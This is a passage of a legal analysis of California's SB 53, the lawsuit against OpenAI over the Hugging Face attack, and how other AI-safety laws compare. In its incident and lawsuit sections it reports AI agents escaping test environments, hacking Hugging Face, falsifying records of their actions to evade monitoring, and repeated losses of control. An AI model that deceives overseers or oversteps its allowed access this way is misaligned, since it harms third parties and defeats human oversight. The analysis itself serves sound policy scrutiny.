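SB 53's ban on misleading statements covers more than its duty to comply, because the ban isn't limited to the framework a company designates under the law. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy isn't part of that framework, so SB 53 doesn't require Anthropic to keep the policy's promises. But the state could sue if Anthropic falsely claimed to have kept one of the policy's promises about catastrophic risk. This narrows, but doesn't close, the gap Gallagher sees between Anthropic's detailed voluntary policy and the thinner framework it designated under the law.

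### What a prosecutor would have to prove

Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalties, so a watchdog such as the Midas Project can complain but can't bring the case itself. In an ordinary civil case the state has to show that its version is more likely than not. For a broken framework, it would need to establish that:

1. the company was a large frontier developer
2. the document was its framework under the law, in the version then in force
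3. the clause, properly read, required some action
4. the event that triggered the clause had happened
5. the company didn't take the action.

OpenAI's dispute with the Midas Project over GPT-5.3-Codex would depend mostly on the third point. The court would decide what the clause meant, treating OpenAI's account of its intentions only as evidence. The state could ask the court to apply a rule from contract law, that ambiguous text is read against whoever wrote it. OpenAI could answer that a framework isn't a contract, and that nobody should pay a penalty under a rule too unclear to follow. SB 53 directs courts to read the act "liberally", but that instruction covers the statute, not a company's own document, so how to read an ambiguous framework remains an open question.

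The state would have to argue for the second point too, because OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex before it published its governance framework. The state would probably say that the Preparedness Framework was the framework the law required of OpenAI at the time. OpenAI could deny this only by pointing to another published document that met those requirements.

SB 53 excuses a misleading statement if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances, but it has no matching excuse for failing to comply. If a company honestly misreads its own rule, skips a safeguard and announces that it has complied, the announcement may be lawful, but skipping the safeguard is still a violation. Good faith might reduce the penalty, which depends on how severe the violation was.

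Critics who object that OpenAI's system cards omit risk tiers have better support in the statute's text than in the framework's. The statute requires a large developer to summarise the "results" of the assessments it makes under its framework, which it may do in a system card. Any tiers OpenAI assigned look very much like results. But if it never assigned any, the state would first have to show that the framework required it to.

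The law doesn't define what counts as one violation. If a company uses a model for 60 days without a required safeguard, a court could count one violation or 60, so the maximum penalty could be $1 million or $60 million. Even the larger sum is small for these companies. Gallagher compares the $1 million cap with OpenAI's $730 billion valuation, which is about the same proportion as 14 cents to someone with $100,000. The threat of having to hand over internal records in a lawsuit is probably a stronger deterrent, and those records could settle many of the cases in which outsiders can't verify compliance.

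### Incidents and employees

A developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

The law defines an incident narrowly. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the law defines such a risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The attack on Hugging Face seems to have met neither condition.

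The attack may still have qualified under another heading, which covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. METR found that some of the agents had falsified records of their actions. The law exempts deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", but OpenAI was testing hacking, not deception. The state would also have to show that the deception demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk, which would be harder. If the attack qualified and OpenAI discovered it on 20 July, the report was due by 4 August.

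Outsiders can't check whether OpenAI filed such a report, because the law exempts these reports from public records requests and the Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymised totals, starting in January 2027.

SB 53 also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. A company can't punish them for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible colleague about a violation of the law, which now includes a breach of the framework the law requires. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel, give the person who reported the problem monthly updates, and share the reports with directors each quarter, withholding a report from any director accused in it.

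An employee who sues over retaliation must show that the disclosure contributed to the punishment. The company then needs "clear and convincing" evidence that it would have done the same without the disclosure, a higher standard than the employee has to meet. Staff in other jobs can still rely on California's general whistleblower law.

SB 53's list of protected recipients leaves out journalists and outside safety testers. OpenAI dismissed three researchers, reportedly for sharing sensitive information with outside security parties. The law's new protections wouldn't cover that kind of disclosure, even if the information revealed a real breach.

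### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California's first big case about frontier model testing relies on older laws. The state served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September 2026 (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026), and Attorney General Rob Bonta sued on 16 November.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites only California's Unfair Competition Law and a Civil Code section on public nuisance in its caption, not SB 53. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) likewise describes two claims, one under each law.

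SB 53 could still come into the case because the Unfair Competition Law covers "unlawful" business practices as well as unfair and fraudulent ones, and a plaintiff can show that a practice was unlawful by showing that it breached another statute. But the lawsuit is not a standalone action for SB 53 penalties, and no such action appears to have become public by late November.

The allegation most relevant to framework compliance is that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards couldn't contain its models. The state doesn't identify a policy or clause in that passage, so it could mean the Preparedness Framework, the governance framework, or rules that OpenAI never published. The state will have to be much more specific to win on this point.

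California also alleges that OpenAI

- assured the public that it tested models in secure environments with robust monitoring, when it did not
- ignored or missed signs, in the weeks before the attack, that agents had escaped
- admitted to the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing
- answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications.

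NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) adds that the state accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety.

These allegations are all untested, though some have more support than others. OpenAI has acknowledged that it missed early warnings and left the relevant evaluations without automated monitoring. To prove deception, the state still needs particular statements that were misleading when OpenAI made them. Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", but IBTimes UK points out that these are losses of control that OpenAI reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

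OpenAI's Drew Pusateri told NPR California seemed to be singling the company out for a problem all the leading labs have found. In a statement to the Associated Press, he cited OpenAI's technical and independent reports, its stronger safeguards and its new system for identifying misaligned behaviour (Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)). He also said OpenAI had worked constructively with the Attorney General's office and would continue to.

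He has a point about other companies, since Anthropic and Meta have both said that their systems hacked into places they shouldn't have. But his complaint is about selective enforcement, and the statement doesn't answer the allegation that OpenAI failed to follow its own policies, which doesn't depend on what its rivals did.

The remedies may explain why California chose the older laws. SB 53 provides a civil penalty for breaking a framework but doesn't mention a court order to fix the problem. In this case the state wants the court to make OpenAI introduce monitoring and secure testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). It also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

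The civil penalties are $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If the court counted 80 incidents against the two named defendants, the total would be

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000.

However, California courts have sometimes counted a separate violation for each person misled. Counted that way, a misleading statement to one million people could cost a defendant up to $2.5 billion, so the older law's small penalties can add up to more than any likely penalty under SB 53.

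Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), summarising a POLITICO report, says that Bonta signed a binding agreement with OpenAI when he cleared its restructuring in 2025. The agreement reportedly requires a committee inside OpenAI to review each model's safety and security. If so, the agreement may be enforceable too, and it has an advantage over any framework because OpenAI presumably can't rewrite it alone.

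The case is at an early stage. Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety* reported that Bonta repeated his accusations in his newsletter the following Sunday, with no new filing.

Florida had sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 June, before the Hugging Face attack. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) relies on similar legal grounds, a law against deceptive and unfair trade practices and public nuisance, but concerns ChatGPT. It accuses OpenAI of marketing the chatbot as safe and reliable while the chatbot encouraged suicides, helped mass shooters and harmed children. A win for Florida might establish that a company can be liable for its public safety claims, but it would show little about whether OpenAI followed its framework.

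Several nonprofits, including Public Citizen, have also reportedly sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX to stop further AI development. They argue that the companies can't adequately control their systems, an objection to the development itself regardless of what the companies' frameworks require.

### How other laws compare

A law can test a framework's content, the company's observance of it, or both.

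| Rule | Content | Observance |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Barely; the framework must address ten subjects | Yes |
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice, enforceable since August 2026 | Yes | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Barely; much like SB 53 | Yes |
| Illinois's annual audits, from 2028 | Only as far as the audit standard goes beyond the company's own rules | Yes |
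| California's 2026 laws on auditors | Not directly | Not directly |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | No legal test | No legal test |

The European rules are the most demanding. The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and companies can show that they do this by following the voluntary Code of Practice. Those that sign the code's safety chapter must write a framework, give it to the European Commission's AI Office, and assess at least once a year whether it is adequate and whether they have followed it.

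Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself, order a company to reduce a risk and, if necessary, restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, 3% is $600 million, or 600 times SB 53's cap for one violation.

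A company that breaches its own framework doesn't automatically violate the AI Act. The Commission would have to show that the breach also violated one of the Act's duties. Nor can a company escape its duty to reduce systemic risks by writing a weak framework, because that duty applies whatever the framework contains. The drawback is that much of the evidence goes to the Commission and not to the public.

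New York's law, like California's, requires companies to publish safety frameworks and follow them, but doesn't set minimum safeguards. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and has a higher maximum penalty of $3 million for repeat violations.

SB 53 does not include the third-party audits that were in SB 1047, an earlier bill also written by state senator Scott Wiener. In February 2026 Wiener predicted that they could return under California's next governor (Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026)). Illinois will have annual audits from 2028. California's 2026 laws on auditors affect who does the checking, which matters because companies usually choose and pay their own reviewers.

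The White House Accord is voluntary and, as NPR notes, not binding on the companies that signed it. A company that ignored it would break a public promise but not the law.

Federal law could also remove some of these duties by overriding SB 53. President Trump issued an executive order in December 2025 discouraging state regulation of AI. Gallagher reports that the White House's legislative recommendations of March 2026 would override state AI laws without replacing them with a federal requirement for safety frameworks. Neither document repeals SB 53, since a recommendation isn't a law and an executive order can't by itself cancel a state statute.

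### Who should write the rules

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who worked on AI in the Trump White House, has said that SB 53's lack of prescriptive standards is arguably a strength. In Gallagher's summary, Ball thinks the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards, and that technologists should take the lead. The record of the frameworks gives him some support. Anthropic wrote a sixfold safety margin into its first policy, then found it didn't know how to measure one. If a legislature had put the same margin into a statute, every developer would have had to claim a precision that nobody had, and correcting the mistake would have taken a new law.

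The Midas Project argues that rules written by the companies "will converge on the weakest rules". Gallagher traces the argument to Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard their scaling policies once they became inconvenient. They argued that because training a frontier model costs so much, a company depends on investors and suppliers of computing power who won't tolerate commitments that reduce returns. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, gave a similar reason in 2026, telling TIME that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

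Legal enforcement can make this worse. Suppose each duty in a framework has a 2% chance of leading to a provable breach in a given year, independently of the others. With 40 duties, the chance of at least one breach is

1 − 0.98^40 ≈ 55%.

With ten duties it falls to about 18%. The company can get that reduction by deleting 30 sentences, without making any model safer. It can get a similar benefit by changing "will" to "may". A careful lawyer would suggest both, especially if the law penalises companies for breaking commitments but not for failing to make them.

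The looser documents that Anthropic and OpenAI wrote for the law are consistent with this incentive, but they are weak evidence about motives because both companies kept their more detailed voluntary frameworks. Soon after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, but it gave other reasons.

Gallagher concedes that Ball is probably right about policymakers and technical standards, but she would have neither group draft them. She points to American financial reporting, where an expert nonprofit writes the accounting standards and a federal regulator oversees it. She also cites a proposal by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, in which the government would set the outcomes and license competing private bodies to work out how to achieve them.

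Accounting is an encouraging precedent but an easier subject, because people have kept accounts for centuries and nobody yet has a good test for long-range autonomy. Licensed private bodies could adapt faster than a legislature. If developers could choose among them, though, the bodies would face the same pressure towards weak rules, because they could compete for developers by being lenient.

Legislators could also reduce the incentive to write less by requiring every framework to specify, for each serious risk, what result triggers action, who must act, by when, and what evidence the public will see. Ball's objection has little force against such a rule, because developers would still choose the technical thresholds. A company could still set them too high, but it could no longer avoid a breach by leaving them out.
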